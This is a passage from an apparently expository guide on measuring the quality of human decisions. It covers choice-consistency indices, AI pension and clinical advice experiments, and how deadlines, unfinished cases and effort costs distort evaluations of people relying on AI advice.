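| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 4 kg, 2 kg | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

In week 1, the shopper turned down the second basket although it cost only 8. In week 2, the shopper turned down the first basket, which now cost 8. If more fruit is always better, no fixed preference fits both choices.

The Afriat Efficiency Index, which economists also call the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious such conflicts are. The evaluator multiplies every budget by the same number *e*, which is at most 1, and counts only the alternatives that the shopper could still have afforded. The index is the largest *e* at which no conflict remains, so someone whose choices never conflict scores 1. With *e* = 0.9, the shopper has 9 euros and the other basket costs 8, so the conflict remains. With *e* = 0.8, the other basket costs exactly as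 much as the reduced budget. The shopper might then like both equally, so the conflict disappears and the index is 0.8.

Conflicts can also involve more than two baskets, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) sets out the proof that choices without any such cycle fit some stable set of preferences that favors more over less.

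### What a score of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021) argues in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that an index of 0.8 doesn't show that the shopper wasted 20% of their income, although researchers often interpret it that way. That interpretation seems to fit the fruit example, because buying each basket in the other week would have cost 16 euros instead of 20. But in Echenique's example, two purchases cost 1 each, and the alternative basket would have cost 0.5 on one occasion and 0.8 on the other. The index is again 0.8, because removing one of the two comparisons is enough to end the conflict, but swapping the purchases would have saved 35%.

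Polisson and Quah defend the index but give it a narrower meaning. If it is 0.8, the shopper could have been just as satisfied spending about 20% less on at least one purchase, whatever their preferences. Under at least one possible preference, that saving is not much more than 20% on any purchase. Echenique accepts this interpretation, under which the index does not measure the share of total income wasted. Claims about waste remain common. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, conclude from the barcode records of 1,664 Danish households that the average household wastes almost half its day-to-day budget, which a low Afriat index alone could not establish.

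The index also depends on the worst conflict, not the number of conflicts. In another of Echenique's examples, one shopper follows the same preference in nine periods out of ten and another alternates between two opposite preferences, yet both score 0.8. Echenique also constructs pairs in which the shopper with less stable preferences scores higher.

A conflict isn't always a mistake, either. The fruit shopper may have had guests in week 1 who eat only pears. A high score also means little if the test was easy. If only the budget changes, and not prices, no combination of purchases can produce a conflict, so researchers check how badly random choices would score.

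### Whether consistency carries over between settings

If the index measured a general ability to decide well, people who score high in one setting should score high in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. In each of 22 rounds, the customers divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would count. The researchers also calculated an index from two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases.

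The average consistency score was about 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, far above what random choices would produce. But the scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result. In a second experiment with 302 people, correlations were 0.25 to 0.41 between three tasks that involved risk, sharing money with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes. Within the supermarket, correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 between types of food and from 0.11 to 0.19 between time periods.

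A customer's supermarket score in one two-year period barely predicted their score in another, so it could hardly have predicted their choices in an experiment. The supermarket choices were also noisier. By one test, 77% of people chose more consistently than chance in the experiment, but only 23% did in the supermarket. The lack of correlation between the two settings may therefore reflect poor measurement as well as real differences between them. Either way, an organisation can't use a budgeting test to tell which staff will decide consistently at work.

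### Judging the same case twice

Most professional judgments don't involve prices and budgets. For these, *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. An expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones, so the index is

variation between cases / variation between repeats of the same case.

Evaluators usually measure both as mean squares, the averages of squared differences used in analysis of variance. In this invented example, three port officers rate how suspicious three shipments are, from 0 to 100, and rate them again some weeks later:

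| Officer | Shipment A | Shipment B | Shipment C | Between cases | Between repeats | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 20 | 40, 50 | 70, 80 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |
| Second | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Third | 90, 80 | 60, 50 | 30, 20 | 1,800 | 50 | 36 |

An index near 1 is typical of random ratings, so the second officer doesn't reliably tell these shipments apart. The first and third officers have the same high index but rank the shipments in opposite orders, so they can't both be right. An officer who rated every shipment 50 would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't get a high index, because the variation between cases would also be zero. Rating shipments by the colour of the container, however, could produce a very high index.

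The index needs only one person, unlike measures of agreement between raters, but that person must not recognise the repeated cases. An evaluator can change names and other irrelevant details and leave some weeks between the two ratings.

Researchers have checked the index on tasks with known answers. Twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target from several distances, and the researchers calculated the index from how far the ball rolled, without using the position of the target. The golfers' ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking on accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. The people in each task had the same aim and knew roughly how to achieve it. The index may work less well for officers who disagree about what makes a shipment suspicious.

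### AI advice on a pension

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied a decision that depends on the person's aims. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. A table showed each product's past returns, its risk grade and the standard deviation of its returns. Participants then saw an AI system's portfolio and could revise their own. A computer simulation of the final portfolio determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, so both return and risk affected the bonus.

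Chance decided which of two recommendations each participant saw, and whether a short rationale came with it. The researchers had generated one recommendation with GPT-4 Turbo and the other with GPT-4o, two OpenAI models of the time, using the same table of products. The figures below follow from the researchers' method, which treats the products' returns as uncorrelated:

| | Aggressive advice | Conservative advice |
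|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | 60% | 20% |
| Expected annual return | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| Standard deviation | 9.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.54 | 0.61 |

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half the distance. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of the advice's content by placing each portfolio on a line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1). The groups given the two recommendations ended up 0.37 apart, so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. The rationale made no clear difference.

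These figures measure influence, and a good portfolio needs a separate measure. Choi and colleagues used expected return, standard deviation and the Sharpe ratio, which is

(expected return − return on the safe product) / standard deviation.

Compared with the conservative advice, the aggressive advice raised participants' expected return by 1.2 percentage points and the standard deviation by 2.1, with no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio. Which advice people received could still have mattered, because the Sharpe ratio is a suitable score only for savers who want as much extra return as possible for each unit of risk, and many savers want something else.

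Someone who can't afford any loss might put everything into Product 1, which guarantees the money invested. The formula uses Product 1 as the safe product, so this saver's Sharpe ratio is 0. Someone who put everything into Product 9 would score only slightly lower, at −0.02, even though Product 9 returned less than Product 1 over every period in the table and had a standard deviation of 21 points.

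Another saver might need a return of 6% a year to retire. The conservative portfolio has the higher Sharpe ratio, but to earn 6% with it, this saver would have to borrow about one and a half times the balance and invest that too, which the experiment didn't allow. The ranking of the two recommendations also depends on the assumption that the products are uncorrelated. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2, the aggressive portfolio would have the higher ratio.

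### Options that are worse in every respect

An evaluator can sometimes identify a bad choice without knowing how a person weighs return against risk. An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Product 9, for example, returned less than Product 8 over every period, and its returns varied slightly more. Savers with very different attitudes to risk would all do better with Product 8.

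For a mixture of products, the evaluator has to compare whole portfolios, because losses on one product may coincide with gains on another. Both of the AI's recommendations fail this test, using the same assumptions as before:

| Change to the recommendation | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: move 5% of the balance from Product 10 to Product 4 | 2.9% → 3.1% | 3.3 → 3.2 |
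| Aggressive: move 5% of the balance from Product 11 to Product 8 | 6.0% → 6.1% | 9.6 → 9.0 |

A participant who copied either recommendation exactly would therefore have chosen a dominated portfolio, though not a disastrous one. The evaluator should report whether a better alternative exists and how much better it is.

Participants were poor at applying this test themselves. Choi and colleagues report that 27% believed their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers asked about these beliefs only after the decision, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

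The test often gives no answer because neither recommendation dominates the other. For example, one may have the higher return and the other the lower risk. The evaluator also needs a complete list of what matters to the person. A saver might accept a lower return from a fund that avoids weapons manufacturers, and a table showing only returns and risks would make that choice look like a mistake.

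### Whether a choice matches stated values

Medical researchers often ask patients what they want in order to test decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. Researchers usually count a choice as good if it is informed and matches the patient's values. *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* applies this measure to breast cancer screening. In that study, a woman makes an informed choice if she knows enough about screening and either has a positive attitude to it and takes part, or has a negative attitude and doesn't.

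The result depends on where researchers set the thresholds. In *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a Dutch study of pregnant women, good knowledge meant at least four correct answers out of six. Women also rated the scan on four five-point scales, and a total above 14 counted as a positive attitude. One more wrong answer could turn an informed choice into an uninformed one. In *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation*, Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues (2016) criticise both the thresholds and the reduction of informed choice to a yes or no. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by reporting knowledge separately from whether the choice matched the person's attitude.

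Decision aids seem to help patients make choices that match their values. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 trials. In the 21 that measured this, patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values (95% confidence interval, 1.44 to 2.13). If 40% of patients did so without an aid, about 70% would do so with one. The reviewers are only moderately confident in this result because so few of the trials measured it, as Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains.

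Some of the improvement may come from how the aids work. *Clarifying Values*, a review of methods for helping patients identify their priorities, found an apparent advantage for tools that show how well each option fits the patient's stated values. A patient who picks the tool's top-ranked option will score well even if the stated values were a hasty guess.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), an experiment on the choice between surgery and targeted radiotherapy, gives some reason for this concern. A tool of this kind improved the match, but participants didn't feel clearer about their values or less conflicted. The researchers also designed their measure of the match after collecting the data. For some groups, they inferred which treatment a person should prefer from the person's top-ranked consideration, or from the second-ranked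 one if the first was a high chance of survival. Someone who cared about survival above all could therefore count as having chosen against their own values.

### When trusted experts disagree

In emergencies, there may be no time to ask people about their values, and experts' values may differ. In the Moment, the battlefield triage programme that DARPA announced in 2022, scores algorithms by how closely they match a particular decision-maker. The idea comes from medical imaging, where specialists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places. By this standard, an algorithm is as good as the specialists if its line falls within the range of theirs. The attributes to match might include how someone responds to time pressure or which principles they use to prioritise care, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023).

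*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams measured two such attributes: how strongly a medic favours saving as many lives as possible, and how strongly the medic favours patients who will function well afterwards. Medics answer a series of triage questions, and their answers form a distribution, because someone can lean one way without always choosing it. The researchers compare this with the algorithm's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more. They then show people the decisions of unnamed decision-makers and ask whether they would trust those decision-makers and delegate to them.

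In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not predict trust. After the researchers changed the scenarios and retrained the algorithms, a closer match predicted trust for saving lives but not for patients' later functioning. They then developed a new way to measure the attributes, and when they applied it to the same data, a closer match predicted trust for both. This last result needs confirmation with new data, because they changed the scoring after seeing a weak result. The profiles were also rough. Preliminary analysis had suggested asking each person 30 to 50 questions, but the first trial used about 12 for each attribute.

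Even a reliable match between medic and algorithm would not show that the medic's decisions are good, because the match is measured against the medic. Two medics with opposite priorities could each have a perfectly matched algorithm. Trust does not show this either, since people may trust someone who shares their mistakes.

An evaluator could, however, use a medic's profile to study the effect of advice. Suppose a medic treats several moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient in eight out of ten cases when working alone, but in only three out of ten similar cases when advised by a system. The system may have supplied facts that the medic had missed, or the medic may have adopted the system's priorities in place of their own. The evaluator would have to look at the cases to find out. Cohn and colleagues point out that a medic who wants to save the most lives may turn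 to the most critical patients once enough others are safe, so a change in behaviour need not mean a change in values.

### Consistency with the wrong aim

The central objection to consistency tests is that people can pass them by copying a consistent system. For example, a shopping assistant might always spend half the budget on apples and half on pears. At the earlier prices, it would buy 5 kg of apples and 2.5 kg of pears in week 1, and the reverse in week 2. Each basket would have been over budget in the other week, at 12.50 euros, so the choices don't conflict and the Afriat index is 1. A shopper who dislikes pears but follows this assistant therefore gets a perfect score, higher than the 0.8 of the shopper who chose without help.

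The same happens with repeated cases. An officer who copies a fixed risk score gives the same answer each time a case is repeated, so the variation between repeats is zero and the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index has no upper limit. The index would be just as high if the software scored the risk of unpaid duty when the port's aim was to find weapons.

Conflicting choices can't all be the best way to pursue one unchanging aim, so a conflict is evidence that something went wrong. Consistent choices fit some aim, but it may be the automated system's rather than the person's, so passing a consistency test doesn't show that the decisions were good.

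Asking people about their aims after they have seen the advice may not help, because the advice can influence their answers. Chen and colleagues cite research on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary starting number affects how much people think something is worth, although they still respond sensibly to changes in price and quality. A system's first suggestion could have a similar effect, so the evaluator should record people's aims before they see it.

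Randomly varying the advice can help test fit even if nobody recorded people's aims. In the pension experiment, participants saw one of two recommendations at random, so the two groups had the same aims on average, but they chose portfolios with different levels of risk. Unless participants were almost indifferent between those levels, some must have chosen a portfolio that suited them less well than another available one.

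## How time limits distort the scores

People who decide with a system's help usually have a queue of cases and limited time to get through it. Spending longer on one case leaves less time for the others, so a score that treats each decision separately can reward people who leave most of their cases undecided.

Suppose two people each have 600 seconds to decide 20 cases, and a perfect decision scores 1. Thinking a case through takes 60 seconds and scores 0.90 on average, while following the system takes 20 seconds and scores 0.75. Dana thinks every case through, finishes 10 and scores 9 in total. Eli follows the system on all 20 and scores 15, with 200 seconds to spare. Eli's total is higher even though Dana's decisions are better on average.

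Both could have scored higher. Thinking a case through takes 40 seconds longer than following the system, so Eli could have used the spare 200 seconds to think through 5 of the 20 cases. The score would then have been 5 × 0.90 + 15 × 0.75 = 15.75. If unfinished cases count as zero, this is the time-feasible best, the highest score anyone could reach within the time allowed.

Now suppose that when time runs out, the organisation acts on the system's suggestion in every unfinished case. Dana's 10 unfinished cases earn 0.75 each, for a total of 9 + 7.5 = 16.5. Eli still has 15, so the ranking reverses although both made the same decisions as before. Dana's score equals the new time-feasible best, because spending 20 seconds to approve a suggestion that would take effect anyway gains nothing.

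More generally, Dana scores higher if an unfinished case is worth more than 0.6. The evaluator therefore has to find out what happens to these cases. A container that no officer gets to might leave the port unopened or wait for the next shift, and the two outcomes have different payoffs.

### Benchmarks that ignore the clock

With unlimited time, the best policy would be to think through all 20 cases and earn 18 points. Eli's regret against that score is 3 points, but nobody could have avoided 2.25 of them in 600 seconds.

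The error matters most when an evaluator compares teams with different amounts of time. Suppose a colleague at another site has 1,200 seconds for the same 20 cases and also follows the system every time. Eli and the colleague both fall 3 points short of 18. But the colleague has time to think every case through and so gives up all 3 points, whereas Eli gives up only 0.75.

Cassey, Evens and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, calculated the best strategy possible within a time limit for a simple visual task. People compared the directions of two patterns of moving dots, but could look at only one at a time and had a fixed total time. The best strategy is to divide the time in proportion to how noisy each pattern is. If one is twice as noisy as the other and there are 9 seconds, the noisier one should get 6. Participants spent more time on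 the noisier pattern, and the researchers could compare how they divided their time with the best division.

Calculating the benchmark from averages can make it too low. Suppose the 20 cases consist of 10 easy and 10 hard ones, which take equally long:

| | Easy case | Hard case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking it through | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Following the system | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

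Someone who could tell hard cases from easy ones at a glance would think through 5 hard cases and follow the system on the rest. They would score 5 × 0.82 + 5 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.95 = 16.35, which is more than the supposed best of 15.75.

### Cases that nobody finished

Evaluators often leave unfinished cases out of the analysis, which is harmless only if those cases resemble the finished ones. For example, two people might each think through 10 of the same 20 cases, with one choosing the easy cases and the other the hard ones.

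| Treatment of unfinished cases | Finishes the easy cases | Finishes the hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Left out (average score) | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Counted as zero (total) | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| System's suggestion takes effect (total) | 15.3 | 17.7 |

If the system decides the cases a person leaves unfinished, the person who took the hard cases did far better, because the system is nearly as good as a person on the easy ones. Scoring only the finished cases reverses this ranking. It also ignores how many cases each person finished, so someone who completed a single easy case in 600 seconds would score 0.98 too.

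In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested pathology experts with a countdown and excluded anyone who didn't submit a complete set of responses. That rule could remove the people who struggled most with the countdown, although 28 of the 31 experts who completed the first round also took part in the second.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) excluded wrong or careless answers to compare working times at similar quality. This removed 6.3% of answers from people working alone and 4.0% from people with AI help. The exclusions are reasonable for the paper's purpose, but an organisation also pays for the time its staff spend on wrong answers.

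### Advice takes time to read

An evaluator who forgets the 20 seconds it takes to follow the system would conclude that Dana could have thought through 10 cases and followed the system on the other 10 in no extra time. Even with unfinished cases counted as zero, the benchmark would then be 16.5, which nobody could reach.

Advice can even improve every decision and still lower the total score. Suppose Dana reads the system's suggestion before thinking each case through, which raises the average score from 0.90 to 0.95 but also raises the time per case from 60 to 80 seconds. Dana then finishes 7 cases instead of 10 within the time limit, for a total of 6.65 instead of 9. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took 119 seconds longer per case. Whether they would also have achieved more in a shift depends on what else they could have done with that time.

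Yu and colleagues measured how AI help affects the time people spend on 24 short tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take and had 836 others do them, either alone or with GPT-4o. People expected the AI to save about 69 seconds per task. It saved no measurable time overall, but it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The model took about 3 seconds to respond, and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and dealing with the replies. On one logic problem, people with AI help took 111 seconds longer than those without it, partly because the model's answers were long and hard to follow.

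People accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but with AI they took almost a minute longer than they predicted. Someone with a deadline might therefore use AI to save time but finish fewer cases.

A deadline can also make people rely on advice less, because advice takes time to consider. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, both cite earlier work in which people answered first and then saw the system's answer. People were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they had more time to reconsider.

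### When a deadline makes following the system sensible

To reach the time-feasible best of 15.75, a person has to accept the system's suggestion without checking it on 15 of the 20 cases. If the system's mistakes are spread evenly, this person accepts at least three quarters of them. By the usual definition, that is heavy over-reliance, but checking more cases would have earned the person less. With 1,200 seconds, the same person should check every suggestion.

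Swaroop and colleagues studied how time pressure affects over-reliance. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules to their symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, a correct but second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one nothing. The system suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, and a second-best or wrong one 20% of the time each. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, some only after giving a first answer, and some never. (A further group received a random mixture of the three.)

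In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half of the groups saw a clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The countdown only added pressure, since people could still answer after it reached zero. In the table, over-reliance is the share of second-best or wrong suggestions that participants followed. The last column is the average score divided by the average time, so it is approximate.

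| | Score per alien | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no clocks | 0.66 | 86 | | 28 |
| No advice, clocks | 0.51 | 44 | | 42 |
| Advice at once, no clocks | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 36 |
| Advice at once, clocks | 0.74 | 41 | 59% | 65 |
| Advice after a first answer, no clocks | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 36 |
| Advice after a first answer, clocks | 0.76 | 55 | 44% | 50 |

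Among people who saw the advice immediately, time pressure raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, but their score per alien hardly fell and they earned almost 80% more points per hour. An evaluator who looked only at over-reliance would wrongly conclude that time pressure had made their decisions much worse.

Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm the wrong medicine does to an alien. Under time pressure, the group that answered first would do better if each missed point also did more than about 2.1 points of harm. But that result would rest on a difference of 0.02 in the score per alien, which could easily be chance. Participants were told to treat patients correctly and to treat as many as they could, but not how to weigh one against the other. Without that weighting, an evaluator can't say which participants relied on the system too much.

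In a more realistic task, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a system's estimate. For half of the images, the experts had a 10-second countdown. The countdown raised the average weight they gave to the system's estimate from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers interpret this as stronger anchoring, a bias towards a number one has just seen.

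When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. It did not affect the system's error, so the experts had good reason to give the system's estimate more weight. If 0.48 was the best weight without a countdown, and the experts' errors were independent of the system's, the earlier formula for the best weight on a numerical estimate gives 0.54 with a countdown. Nobody knows whether 0.48 was right, but the increase in the weight the experts gave the system's estimate is not by itself evidence of a stronger bias.

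Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a wrong estimate from the system led an expert to abandon a correct judgment about whether a sample had enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In these cases, the experts' average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Giving more weight to the system's estimate would increase the error whenever that estimate is badly wrong, even if doing so is the best policy overall.

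In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 freelance developers built web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of those steps that AI saved. The share averaged 45% with the one-hour limit and 31% with the four-hour limit. This is not independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance on AI, because the researchers had assumed that effect from earlier research and used the experiment to check their measure.

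Developers who handed over more of the work generally understood their own code less well afterwards. That matters if they have to maintain the code, but may not if it is a throwaway prototype. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore argue that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the goal. Some developers relied on AI a lot and still understood their code well, because they used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task.

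### Stopping before the evidence is in

Even without a deadline, people have to decide when they have gathered enough information. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people each steered an on-screen ship among six other ships, one of which was secretly hunting or shadowing theirs. Each move revealed more about how the other ships responded. They had to make at least 5 moves and could make up to 35. From the sixth move, a system highlighted the ship it rated most suspicious, and in simulations its accuracy rose to about 94% after 24 moves.

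Participants stopped after 16 moves on average with the system's help and 20 without it. They were right 75% of the time with the system and roughly half the time without it, but the system itself was right 87% of the time. Following the system would therefore have raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and waiting until the system reached its highest accuracy might have added another 7.

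It is harder to tell whether the participants stopped too early. At about two seconds per move, eight more moves would have taken 16 seconds on each of the 16 trials with the system. They should have continued if only accuracy mattered, but they were online workers in a session of about 45 minutes, and finishing sooner had some value to them.

A newer experiment with a similar task, *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training helps. Participants first had to gather a lot of evidence and use the system often. When they could then choose how much to do, they did less of both than the training had required, but still did better than on trials without the system. The researchers conclude that early experience of good habits can help. However, people in the 2023 experiment also did better with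 the system than without it, and they had no such training. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing trained and untrained people who all use the system.

### How better advice can lead to worse choices

Even a perfectly rational person may gather less information after receiving good advice and then make worse choices. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, describe a mathematical model of how this happens. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient and can order tests first. The tests cost more the more they are expected to reduce the doctor's uncertainty. There are three kinds of patient, and leaving any of them untreated earns 0:

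| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | +1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 | 86% | 100% |

Without advice, the doctor orders tests. These are imperfect, but accurate enough that the doctor treats most of the severely ill patients, almost half of the low-risk ones and very few of those whom treatment would harm. The treatment rates in the table follow from the model's assumptions.

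Now a system tells the doctor with certainty whether the patient is severely ill. If so, the doctor treats the patient without testing. If not, the patient is either low-risk or someone whom treatment would harm, and the second is twice as likely. Testing could still identify some of the low-risk patients, but they gain only 1 each from treatment, too little to justify testing. The doctor had ordered tests mainly to find the severely ill, but those tests had also identified low-risk patients. Now the doctor stops testing and leaves all the low-risk patients untreated.

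| Average per patient | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from treatment decisions | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Payoff minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Decision quality falls by about 18%, but the doctor is much better off once the cost of testing is counted. The doctor makes no mistake and does not trust the system too much, since its reports are always correct.

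Chen and colleagues prove that this loss of quality can't happen, whatever the payoffs, when there are only two possible states, such as contraband or no contraband, but it can happen with three or more. Making advice more informative doesn't always help. If a harmful signal exists, the advice can be gradually improved in a way that first lowers the quality of decisions and then raises it. Under the costs in this example, advice never leaves the doctor worse off after costs, but under other kinds of cost it can lower both the quality of decisions and the doctor's payoff after costs.

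The model assumes that the doctor reasons perfectly and knows exactly how reliable the system is, so it shows that such losses are possible, not how common they are. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether people order fewer tests or review fewer records after receiving advice. A hospital that recorded only final treatments would see them get worse without learning that doctors had stopped testing.

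### When to charge for effort

Whether the advice in this example helped depends on who bears the burden of testing. If the hospital pays for the tests from a budget that could help other patients, the evaluator should subtract their cost, and the advice helped. If the only burden is that the doctor finds testing tedious, the patients' interests are a better standard, and by that standard the advice made the decisions worse. Chen and colleagues leave effort out of their measure of decision quality because the decision-maker often bears it privately and an evaluator can seldom observe it.

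If an evaluator deducts points for time, the deduction per second should be based on what that second could have added to the score on other cases. In the example with 20 cases, where unfinished ones count as zero, thinking through a case instead of following the system takes 40 more seconds and adds 0.15, so a second is worth 0.15 / 40 = 0.00375. At that rate, thinking a case through is worth 0.90 − 60 × 0.00375 = 0.675, and following the system is worth 0.75 − 20 × 0.00375 = 0.675. The two are equally good, which is why the best plan includes some of each.

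If the queue were endless, a person could accept the system's advice on another case in 20 seconds and score 0.75. Each second would then be worth ten times as much, and nobody should think any case through. The right penalty for a minute of thought therefore depends on how much work is waiting.

The evaluator should not deduct points for time that the score already reflects. If Dana and Eli each have 600 seconds, Dana is slower, and the evaluator compares their totals, Dana has already lost points by finishing fewer cases. Subtracting more points for each second would penalise Dana twice for being slow.

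Some researchers combine speed and quality in a single score without a way to set the price. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, proposes a "Cognitive Strain Index", in which lower is better:

α × (time taken / ideal time) + β × error rate.

The evaluator chooses the weights α and β. Suppose the ideal time is 30 seconds per case, and treat the earnings of 0.90 and 0.75 as error rates of 10% and 25%. If both weights are 1, Dana scores 2 + 0.10 = 2.10 and Eli scores 0.67 + 0.25 = 0.92, so Eli does better. If α stays at 1 and β is 10, Dana scores 3.00 and Eli 3.17, so Dana does better. The ranking reverses when β is about 9 times α. An evaluator who can't justify setting β/α above or below 9 has no grounds for ranking them by this score.

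Effort also involves more than time. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AI help saved no time overall, but it lowered people's ratings of how demanding the tasks were by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale. An evaluator who deducts points only for each second spent would miss this benefit. Nobody knows how to convert these ratings into payoff points, so it is best to report felt effort separately.

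### Testing at more than one deadline

A result found under one deadline may not apply under another. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a fictional water pollution case and asked them to write an essay on whether the city council should accept the polluter's settlement offer. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. People in a pilot study with no time limit had taken about 20. Participants in the main study could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of their time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors and invented facts.

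With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did better, averaging 3.80 with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 for people who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who had begun on their own tended to write better essays, and they gained far more from the extra time. There is strong evidence that the chatbot's effect depended on the time limit, although the differences among the 30-minute groups were less clear. An organisation that tested only the 10-minute version would have good reason to give staff the chatbot at once, but it might make them wait if it had tested only the 30-minute version.

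The same thing happens with Dana and Eli if unfinished cases count as zero:

| Time allowed | Thinks every case through | Always follows the system | Time-feasible best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 4.5 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 600 seconds | 9.0 | 15.0 | 15.75 |
| 900 seconds | 13.5 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| 1,200 seconds | 18.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 |

Dana overtakes Eli at 1,020 seconds. An evaluator who doesn't know how busy the workplace will be can report that figure instead of a single winner.

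Testing different people at each deadline is usually better than testing the same people repeatedly. In their first experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute shifts with and without clocks. Those who had worked with the clocks kept up the faster pace after the clocks disappeared, and the researchers found no clear effect of time pressure on over-reliance. They did find one in their larger experiment, in which each person worked under only one condition.

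The deadlines should also resemble the time pressure people face at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, not because each image has a countdown. A pathologist with a long queue could still spend a few seconds on an obvious sample and several minutes on a difficult one, but a fixed 10-second countdown prevents this.

Plotting quality against time lets an evaluator reject any way of working that is both slower and worse than another, without choosing weights. In the aliens experiment, people under time pressure who had no advice scored 0.51 in 44 seconds, while those who saw the advice at once scored 0.74 in 41, so working without advice was worse on both measures. The group that answered before seeing the advice scored 0.76 in 55 seconds. To choose between this group's way of working and seeing the advice at once,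 the evaluator has to decide whether an extra 0.02 in quality is worth 14 more seconds.

A table that reports scores both per decision and per hour shows the same trade-off. Dana earns 0.90 points per decision and 54 per hour, while Eli earns 0.75 per decision and 135 per hour. Eli's hourly figure assumes that more cases are waiting. If there are only 20 cases, Eli can't use the spare 200 seconds to earn more by following the system, and should spend them thinking some of the cases through.

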